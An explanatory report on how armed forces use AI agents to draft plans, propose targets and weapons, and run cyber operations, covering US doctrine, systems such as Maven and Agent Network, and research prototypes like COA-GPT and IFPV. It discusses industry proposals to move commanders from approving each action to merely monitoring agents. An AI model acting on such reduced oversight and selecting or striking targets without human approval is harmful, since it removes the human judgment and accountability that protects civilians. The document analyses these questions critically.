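# AI agents in military operations: drafting plans, selecting weapons, and how often they get it wrong

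## What would an AI agent do with a military order?

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over several steps, without a person prompting each one. Most agents today run on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, code or commands in response to instructions. Armed forces are interested in agents because much of a military operation is work on documents and data, such as reading reports, comparing options, writing orders, and assigning aircraft and guns to targets. An agent with access to the right systems could in principle draft an operations plan from a commander's order. The plan specifies what each force does, where, when and with what means. The agent could then choose the weapons and send the tasks to the units or machines that carry them out.

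The January 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The ethicist Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, cites that passage as one sign that such systems are coming, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how far along they are.

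### Agents, chatbots and drone software

*AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, an October 2024 Belfer Center paper by two US officers on fellowships at Harvard, distinguishes AI agents from popular language models, which needed a separate prompt for each simple task. An agent works through a series of tasks toward a complex objective. A chatbot and an agent may use the same model, but the software around it differs. As Davidovic describes the agent's loop, the model receives a goal and a description of the situation, breaks the goal into smaller tasks, and calls a tool such as a database, a search or a piece of code. It then checks the result against the goal and repeats the process if the goal has not been met. The agent also keeps a record of earlier steps, which it uses in later ones.

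Her example is a commander who says in the middle of an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and asks which one. Older command software can't handle this request because it only watches for things programmers specified in advance, such as an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low. An agent could turn the request into a search across all the sensors, find that three cameras had caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and return the most likely truck with reasons. The case is hypothetical, but it illustrates the kind of machine armies hope to buy, one that accepts a new goal in plain language.

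Image-recognition software in a drone does far less than an agent. It takes pixels from a camera and returns a label and a position. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The software on board could correct the flight path after the radio link dropped and identify and rank targets by computer vision, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. People had already planned the raid and picked the airfields. An agent would do that earlier work, and could use recognition software as a tool.

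The two kinds of software also go wrong in different ways. If a recognition program labels a tractor as a tank, a person who looks at the picture may notice, and Davidovic accepts that human checks can reduce this sort of error. An agent may already have chosen which sensor to point, which report to rely on and which discrepancy to ignore, so the person at the screen sees only the information left after those choices.

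### The path of an order

US forces publish much of their doctrine, so the American process is easy to follow. It has two interlocking parts, planning and targeting. The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* teaches planning as a fixed series of steps from initiation to a finished order. The Army's own procedure, described in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, is similar. The last public edition of the joint targeting doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). An example from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* helps illustrate the stages. In it, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a particular time to trap enemy forces.

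The commander first states the objective, sets priorities and decides which actions subordinates may take against targets. Staff officers then analyze the mission to work out what the order requires, which forces they have and what limits apply.

Next they draft several courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives five tests for a draft. The force must be able to carry it out with the time, space and resources available. The expected result must justify the sacrifices. The draft must also accomplish the task and its purpose, differ from the other drafts, and cover every task in the order. The staff tests each draft in a war game against the enemy's likely responses and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes it up as a plan or order.

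The bridge now has to be approved as a target. Intelligence analysts build a file on how much the enemy depends on it and how long repairs would take. A validation board checks the proposed target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own limits on when and how it may use weapons. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The air, land and naval components nominate validated targets, and the joint commander approves a ranked list, which may well be longer than the available weapons can cover.

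Specialists called weaponeers match weapons to targets. Their models use the target's size, shape and hardness, and the altitude and angle of the attack, to estimate the probability of damage or the number of weapons needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each estimate holds only for the conditions entered, and that it leaves out whether the aircraft or missile will survive to reach the target. Separate attrition models cover that. Planners then have to assign the available weapons across the whole list of targets, a problem called weapon-target assignment.

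Trained and certified staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property, and a military lawyer advises the commander on the law. The 2018 doctrine does not allow a mechanical or numerical process alone to decide on a strike that may kill or injure noncombatants. An agent's output at this stage would come from such a process, so the doctrine would treat it as insufficient by itself. Cases above a set threshold go to the secretary of defense or the president.

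Once the commander has approved the plan, the staff issues tasking orders and the units work out their missions in detail. During execution, crews and controllers confirm the target's identity and location and check that hitting it still serves the objective. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again. Targets that turn up too late for this process, usually within the current 24 hours of operations, go through a shorter sequence that the doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

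An agent could attempt nearly every stage, since almost all of them produce text or data. The officers writing for the Belfer Center wanted agents to draft courses of action, reorder the target list as conditions change, predict shortages of fuel and munitions, and write all the orders that follow from a plan. They expected this to save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle, though they did not base that figure on a trial. At present, many people with different training spend those hours applying their judgment. The U.S. Air Force describes targeting as a command function that needs planners, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers, and an agent that handled every stage would take the place of all of them.

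### Four levels of delegation

How much a force hands over can vary a great deal, and the same agent could work at any of the levels below.

| Level | What the agent does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts analyses, courses of action and orders | Everything, including every target and weapon |
| B | Also proposes the weapon for each target | Whether each strike goes ahead |
| C | Plans and executes a whole operation on one order | The order and its limits |
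| D | Starts and executes actions with no specific order | Whether to switch the agent on, and under what standing rules |

Level C is the hard case. Suppose the commander orders the agent to keep enemy armor from crossing the river before dawn. The agent might target the bridge, the tanks, or the fuel trucks behind them, and assign a drone and a warhead to each. If it picks the fuel trucks, it is carrying out a human's order rather than going to war by itself, but no human chose that target.

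Commanders delegate such choices every day. The U.S. Air Force wants airmen at every level to make decisions from the commander's intent when they lose contact with headquarters, and a general never sees most of the targets that subordinates pick. But a subordinate is a person with legal duties, who can question the order, explain the choice later and stand trial for it. Software can't do any of these in a way a court would recognize. Responsibility then falls on the commander who gave the order or the people who built the agent, even though neither knew about the trucks.

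Davidovic sees the problem in how an agent handles intent. If told to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent might set its own sub-goals for surveillance and for identifying and intercepting threats, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Its memory of past engagements can also change the order. The same instruction may therefore lead to different actions in situations that look alike to an observer, who cannot easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake. Davidovic's modest standard for human control is that a person's judgment should be part of the explanation for why one target was hit and not another. She would argue that human judgment is hardly part of that explanation at level C.

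She extends the argument to level B, where it is more contestable. She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person ends up in court because of the officer. In the same way, a person who approves a strike on evidence that an agent has selected may add little beyond a signature. How much they add depends on how often approvers ask for more evidence and catch the omission, which is an empirical question that an analogy can't settle. She also considers the objection that people exercise judgment beforehand, when they design and test the system, and that international negotiators have come some way toward accepting this. She answers that such judgment no longer explains anything once it is far enough from the outcome, but she doesn't specify how far that is.

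### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. Level B keeps a human in the loop for every strike. Level C has a human on the loop at best, and may not have even that if the agent works faster than anyone can follow or the radio link fails.

US policy uses other categories. Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so the US counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. A semi-autonomous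 weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban either kind, but the Department of Defense requires both to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. It adds that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Britain's 2011 definition was much stricter. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, it required a system able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which the article took to mean something close to general artificial intelligence. An agent that turns a plain-language order into tasks is closer to that description than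 the weapons of 2011 were, although people will disagree about whether a language model understands anything.

Even the American wording leaves gaps, and one of them affects level C. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected, and who is responsible if they hit the wrong target. The commander at level C has selected even less, since the order may name an effect but no targets.

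A related dispute is over which part of a system counts as the weapon. If an agent sends coordinates to a hundred simple drones, and each flies to its point and explodes, no drone has selected its own target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software commanding the drones is then itself an autonomous weapon system and that the directive should cover it. That fits a definition based on who selects the target. Whether planning software counts as a "weapon system" is less obvious, and Just Security finds no clear place in the present categories for what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out multi-step actions. CSIS wants the United States to build such software quickly, but it disputes the scope of the rules.

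A machine may also be able to do more than its users let it do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put a human in the loop. The hardware is the same either way, so a change in operating procedure could move the drone from one category to the other without outsiders seeing it.

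Official language adds to the confusion. Before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", although military officials had described it as a requirement. The policy does use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A Senate committee tried to define it in a draft law in June 2026, the same month the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

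The Pentagon rewrote its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop and, where the agent needs no specific order, would reach level D. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not define which decisions are critical.

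## What do armed forces already use AI agents for?

At the end of 2026, armed forces use AI agents mostly for staff work and for preparing options that a person accepts or rejects. Nearly all the public evidence is American. The table places the main US systems on four levels of delegation: drafting (A), proposing weapons (B), carrying out a whole operation on one order (C), and acting with no specific order (D). None of the systems the Pentagon has publicly described runs a physical operation at level C or D.

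| System | What it does | Level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Gives staff commercial chatbots and lets them build simple agents | A | In wide use for unclassified work |
| Thunderforge | Helps regional commands draft and test plans | A | Prototype contract in 2025; deployed, according to promotional material |
| Maven Smart System | Finds possible targets and proposes weapons for them | B | In wide use, including in war |
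| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and offers commanders options | A, probably also B | Launched in June 2026 |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Work on the Army's own computer network | Roughly B | In limited use |
| Army agents for attacking networks | Would hack adversaries' systems | C, if built as planned | In development |

### Staff work on GenAI.mil

The platform with the most users is GenAI.mil, where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions kept it out.

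In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. About half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). At almost the same time, another official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so either the officials counted differently or one of them was wrong. Both figures suggest very wide use, but neither measures how much of it relates to military operations.

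Many of these users have also built agents. In the spring of 2026 they got a Gemini tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. In less than five weeks they made over 103,000 agents and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person, and each agent averaged about eleven. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, so most of the others probably had only a few.

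Some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or "staff estimates", which are part of military planning and describe what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyze financial data and strategy documents. Much of this is ordinary office work. These agents are at level A because a person should review each draft before submitting it.

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He said another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures appear in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* and come from Hetrick, whose team built the tools. He gave no error rates with them.

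Classification rules currently keep these agents away from most war plans, because the platform is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and detailed operations plans and target files are usually secret. That may change, because Mazol said the Pentagon will also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks. If the Pentagon gave staff there the same tools, they could build agents that read real plans. Oversight is already hard on the unclassified side. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defense intelligence security official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

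Computing power is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference where Mazol spoke that the department doesn't have enough of it and must choose the right size of model for each job.

### Thunderforge and the planning staff

Thunderforge is a program for campaign planning, whereas GenAI.mil is a general office tool. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a contract to build a Thunderforge prototype. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI supplies the agents, Microsoft supplies the language model technology, and the weapons maker Anduril supplies a platform that combines sensor data. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which each run US military operations in one region of the world.

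Defense One (2025) reported that the planned tasks were "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". These tasks concern where forces and supplies should go across a region. An agent that helps with them belongs at level A because planners and commanders still decide what to do with its drafts.

It is harder to tell how much of this works. In January 2026, ten months after the contract, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on Scale AI's website, still described an important part of it in the future tense: agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test the assumptions behind each course of action.

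By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, was describing the technology as deployed through Thunderforge at both commands. It also said agents had built in hours a simulation scenario that takes specialists weeks to code. Scale AI's advertisement for the eBook is titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and the digest attributes that time saving to a research organization it does not name. None of this material identifies a real operation that followed a Thunderforge plan. Staff at the two commands probably have the software, but the evidence of its value to them comes from the company that sells it.

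Scale AI wants to go further than level A. Tadross and Jonker argue that a commander who reviews every piece of data by hand creates a "fatal bottleneck" in a fast war, and that commanders should move from in the loop to on the loop. They say the commander would still set the strategic intent and direct the machine's logic, so control would not pass to the software. That may be true of the overall aim, but the agents would make many of the individual choices. This is a proposal for future systems, and Thunderforge's published tasks do not include carrying out a plan.

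### Targets and weapons in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the most important AI system in US targeting. It began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over and built a full command platform.

Maven now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Recognition software marks possible targets on the screen with yellow boxes and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue ones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft, gun or other platform should attack each target, and with which munition. This combination is level B. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and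 approving targets.

Much of Maven is not an agent in the sense used here, because no one gives the system a goal to pursue. Recognition software labels objects, and other programs combine the data. Language models let users work with the results in ordinary language. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* relays a Wired account of how Palantir presented this in demonstrations of its AI platform, which can run Claude.

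In one demonstration, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armored battalion, based on the equipment. The analyst can request a reconnaissance drone for more images and then ask for courses of action. The chatbot lists an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst can send these options to a commander for approval. Once an option is chosen, the software plans routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

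The functions in Palantir's demonstration cover much of the path from a report to an order, but a person prompts several of the steps and a commander chooses among the options. An agent could link these steps on its own. The demonstration is evidence of what Palantir offers its customers, but not of which functions soldiers use in a real headquarters.

Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

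In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives a system stable, long-term funding in the defense budget. He also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office, according to his letter, which Reuters obtained and Newsmax carried in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Feinberg wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone of our strategy".

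Users also report a large gain in speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven, said in March that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware cites a report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure how many targets a staff can process, not how many were correct.

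### Agent Network

Agent Network is meant to bring agents into the same work. The Pentagon announced it on June 25, 2026, as one of seven flagship projects in its January AI strategy. The AI office leads it with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options "within seconds". The release names Palantir, which contributes its work on the command software that underpins Maven, and Lumbra, a newcomer led by veterans and intelligence professionals, which contributes software that coordinates AI systems.

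MeriTalk reported that officials also want the agents to recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand across several systems. The first planned uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will be. Later, units are meant to get agents from a common network instead of each building its own.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The claim about selection is less clear than the one about striking, because the commander chooses from a list that the agent has drawn up. This is Davidovic's worry about level B, which Agent Network reaches if its options include a weapon for each target. The Pentagon's release doesn't describe any technical barrier to stop the agents from doing more, so the statement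 is best read as a description of how the Pentagon intends to use them.

The agents also differ from a chatbot by scanning without waiting for a question. In that respect they fit the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, under which AI is expected to initiate some actions while people monitor. But the agents initiate only analysis. They would be at level D only if they also carried out the resulting actions without a specific order.

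Stanley called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same release said there would be testing throughout "development and fielding". The announcement reads more like a description of a program that is starting than one that is finished. It gives no results from exercises or operations, so it doesn't show whether commanders get better options or only get them faster.

### The war with Iran and the raid in Venezuela

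Combat use is easiest to trace in the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026 and which the US military named Operation Epic Fury. Three weeks into the war, when US forces had carried out thousands of strikes, Reuters described Maven as the military's primary AI operating system. In September Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Maven made it possible to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Processing a target can mean only preparing it for a decision, so this figure is not a count of strikes.

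At the claimed rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could in principle have proposed 13,000 targets in 13 hours. If that rate is anywhere near right, the pace of the war was probably limited by later steps, such as checking and approving targets and getting aircraft and munitions to them, rather than by finding candidates.

Stanley did not explain what "helped" meant for a typical strike. Maven's known functions suggest that it combined intelligence, marked possible targets and proposed weapons. Claude was also part of the system, and the military was using it to speed up the analysis of targets, produce other kinds of intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. It is unclear from the center's description whether Claude worked through several steps as an agent or answered one request at a time.

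U.S. Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and cargo, also tried out AI prototypes during the war, though these were not established systems. Technical experts sat with the command's operators and built dozens of prototype apps, some of which were AI bots. Vincent (2026) reported this in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, based on an interview with the command's own AI chief.

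The public record on human decisions consists mostly of assurances. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions. The officials who praised Maven's speed did not say how many of its proposals people rejected, or how long people spent reviewing each one. These officials also have a stake in the program, which Stanley's office now oversees. Their accounts establish level B use on a large scale, but they do not show that an agent planned any part of the campaign or chose a target that no person approved.

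Much less is known about any use of AI in the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not say whether Claude was used in any particular operation. Claude may have summarized intelligence or helped plan the raid, and these would involve different levels of delegation.

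### Agents on live computer networks

The US military has said more about letting agents act in cyber operations than in any other field. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up a small unit, Task Force Lexington, to build agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. By October, the unit had mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. It trains its agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and has gradually let them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

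The head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He credited a tight framework that treats each agent like a beginner and limits what it can do. The command plans to loosen the limits step by step as the agents improve. Its missions include attacking and defending networks, but Eubank did not say that agents had taken part in an attack.

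In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, Eubank says all work is for now "safeguarded with a human in the loop". He also says that agent teams check in with the human team every day, and that people check the agents' work and retrain them if necessary. If a daily check happens after an agent has acted, the human is on the loop for that action, even if people approve the riskier ones beforehand. The levels of delegation apply only loosely here because most of this work involves no weapon, but it still matters whether people approve an action before it happens or review it afterwards.

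The Army is also buying agents to defend its networks, under a program called Project Griffin. The agents would detect malicious activity and respond to it without waiting for a person. By October, the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies.

The US military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, according to *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an Intercept article based on documents the Army circulated to potential contractors. An agent that pursued such a mission after one order would be at level C. It is not known whether the program has produced a working tool, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

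The Pentagon is also preparing to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defense secretary proposed in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps.

### Other armed forces

NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, which gives European forces access to some of the same level B tools. It isn't clear from the purchase which functions allied commanders use or whether they have relied on them in combat.

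The documented cases in Ukraine involve narrower software. Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, but people did the planning. The drones in Operation Spiderweb also carried out a plan that people had made.

Israel's best-known system, Lavender, also selects targets rather than drafting plans. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the military had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The military replied that it was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The accounts differ on how much the software decided, but neither describes an agent that turns an order into a plan.

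Public claims about China's military AI often come from people arguing for American programs. Tadross and Jonker write that China is reorganizing its forces around "intelligentized warfare" and "command brains" that would overwhelm slower opponents. They use this to argue that the United States should adopt agents, which their company sells. China may well be building such systems, but their post gives no example of a Chinese unit using an agent, so it isn't evidence that China has fielded them.

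## How does software turn an order into a plan and a choice of weapons?

The makers of Thunderforge and Maven have published little about how their software works, so the best descriptions come from research papers, whose designs may not match what armed forces use. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a proposal from South Korean defense researchers, notes that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature the real systems are. But the published designs are similar enough to show how a planning agent works.

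### From the order to a tested plan

Given the order to keep enemy armor from crossing a river before dawn, the software copies it into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input, and adds reference data. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning program of that name from the US Army's research laboratory. Its prompt contains the mission, a description of the terrain, short extracts from doctrine, the commands that the model may give, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. Nobody trains the model for the particular battle, so it has only the prompt and its general knowledge to work from. If the unit list gives the wrong position for an enemy battalion, the plan will use that wrong position.

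Many designs then divide the goal into smaller tasks. For the river order, the tasks might include finding possible crossing points, working out which forces can reach them in time, and predicting how the enemy will react. A developer can give each task to a separate agent, and these agents may all be the same model with different instructions. A model that has to write the whole plan at once can produce one that reads well but is impossible to carry out, for example because an aircraft has two tasks at the same time.

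For some of these tasks the model calls tools, because language models are unreliable at measuring distances or adding up ammunition but can write a request to a program that does this well. The program consults a map, a database or a simulator, and the answer goes back into the prompt. Zhang and Li (2025), of the state-owned defense company China Electronics Technology Group, used this method to assess simulated battles in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*. Their software split the analysis into steps, had the model check its own work, and used separate tools to calculate hit rates and draw charts.

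Three human raters scored its reports on the course of a single battle at about 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for reports the same models wrote from one prompt. The gain on simpler reports was less than one point. Layout made up a fifth of the score, so better analysis explains only part of the improvement.

The model next writes one or more candidate plans in a fixed format that other software can read. In COA-GPT, each plan has a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for every unit. The model must also explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These are four of the five criteria that Marine Corps planners use to test a draft. The explanation doesn't test the plan, however, because a model can argue convincingly that a plan is feasible when it is not.

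A planning agent needs a separate checker. Ordinary code can apply the simpler rules, such as whether every unit has a task and whether any aircraft fires more missiles than it carries. Its answers are certain if the data are right. It is much harder to tell whether the plan would work against an enemy who fights back, so the designers use a simulator for that.

Software can send a failed plan back to the model with the reason it failed. Guo and Bereyhi (2026) tested this in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* on engineering problems, such as dividing transmission power among radio channels. Their software reported errors to the model, such as a list with the wrong number of items or a total that was over budget. With this feedback, the models gave valid answers far more reliably and could handle larger problems, although some errors persisted.

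The loop ends when a plan passes or the software runs out of attempts. The software tests the plan against the data in the system without checking whether that data is accurate. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast of the enemy's actions carries over into the maneuver plan that relies on it.

### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The player's 16 units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo when it received only text, and GPT-4-Vision when it also received a picture of the battlefield. It could order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a specific enemy unit.

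The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in simulated battles. The best of these programs needed 112,000 battles of training, while COA-GPT needed none and wrote a plan in seconds. Its text-only version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement learning programs. Human feedback improved COA-GPT's scores further, and its best version came within 3.4% of the human expert's average score.

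In one feedback message, people told the program to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In another, they told it to split most of the remaining force into two groups and move them toward the enemy's artillery. Some of the tactics in the best plans therefore came from people, and the 3.4% gap is between an expert and a model that had received tactical advice.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the human or the trained programs did. It still came close to the expert's score, partly because each lost unit subtracted 10 points, while each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge added 10. A real commander might not accept losing a unit for either gain. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave each one a single command at the start, whereas the expert and the trained programs could adjust throughout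 the battle.

The test was also easy because most enemy units moved to fixed positions and waited there, and their aircraft flew a set patrol. Each version of COA-GPT played 50 games, but these were only five plans played ten times each, in a game with little randomness. The result shows that a general-purpose model could write a usable plan for this scenario in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how often such a model would do so in other scenarios.

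The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT. In July 2026 the program was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment in California, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders can now direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. Because the program's components can be swapped, researchers can replace the 2024 models with newer ones. The laboratory says COA-GPT could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but it did not publish scores from the exercise.

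### IFPV

COA-GPT uses one model to write the whole plan and tests it against an enemy that hardly reacts. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) differs on both points. Its system, built mainly at Zhengzhou University in China, divides the planning among several agents. Pathfinder proposes routes, and Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time needed. Planner then writes a timed list of actions for every aircraft. A rule-based program called Validator checks the list and returns any violations to Planner for repair.

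The test takes place on a flat simulated map, where bombers and fighters try to destroy a command center behind several layers of air defense. Against defenses that did not adapt, plans written by a single model in one step succeeded in 72% of runs, and plans from the full set of agents succeeded in 86%, a relative improvement of 19.4%. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Without Pathfinder, the success rate was only 65%, lower than for the single model, so splitting up the work does not help by itself.

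They also built a tougher opponent by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, on simulated battles to predict where the attacking aircraft would go. The defenses could then react to the plan as it unfolded. Against this opponent, IFPV's plans succeeded 61% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each writing plans alone, reached about 49%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking reached 3%. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the single model, because IFPV's lead over Gemini could come from dividing the work among agents or from the model those agents use.

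The scores varied greatly depending on the opponent. Each row of the table shows how often one model's plans succeeded against three kinds of defense.

| Plans written by | Scenario | Defense that does not adapt | Defense run by GLM-5 | Defense run by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
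| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, mostly defended worse than software that did not adapt. Some of its averages seem to come from only a few runs, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But a staff that tested Gemini's plans for the easy scenario only against GLM-5 would have seen every attack succeed, while the trained model stopped more than half of the attacks in that scenario.

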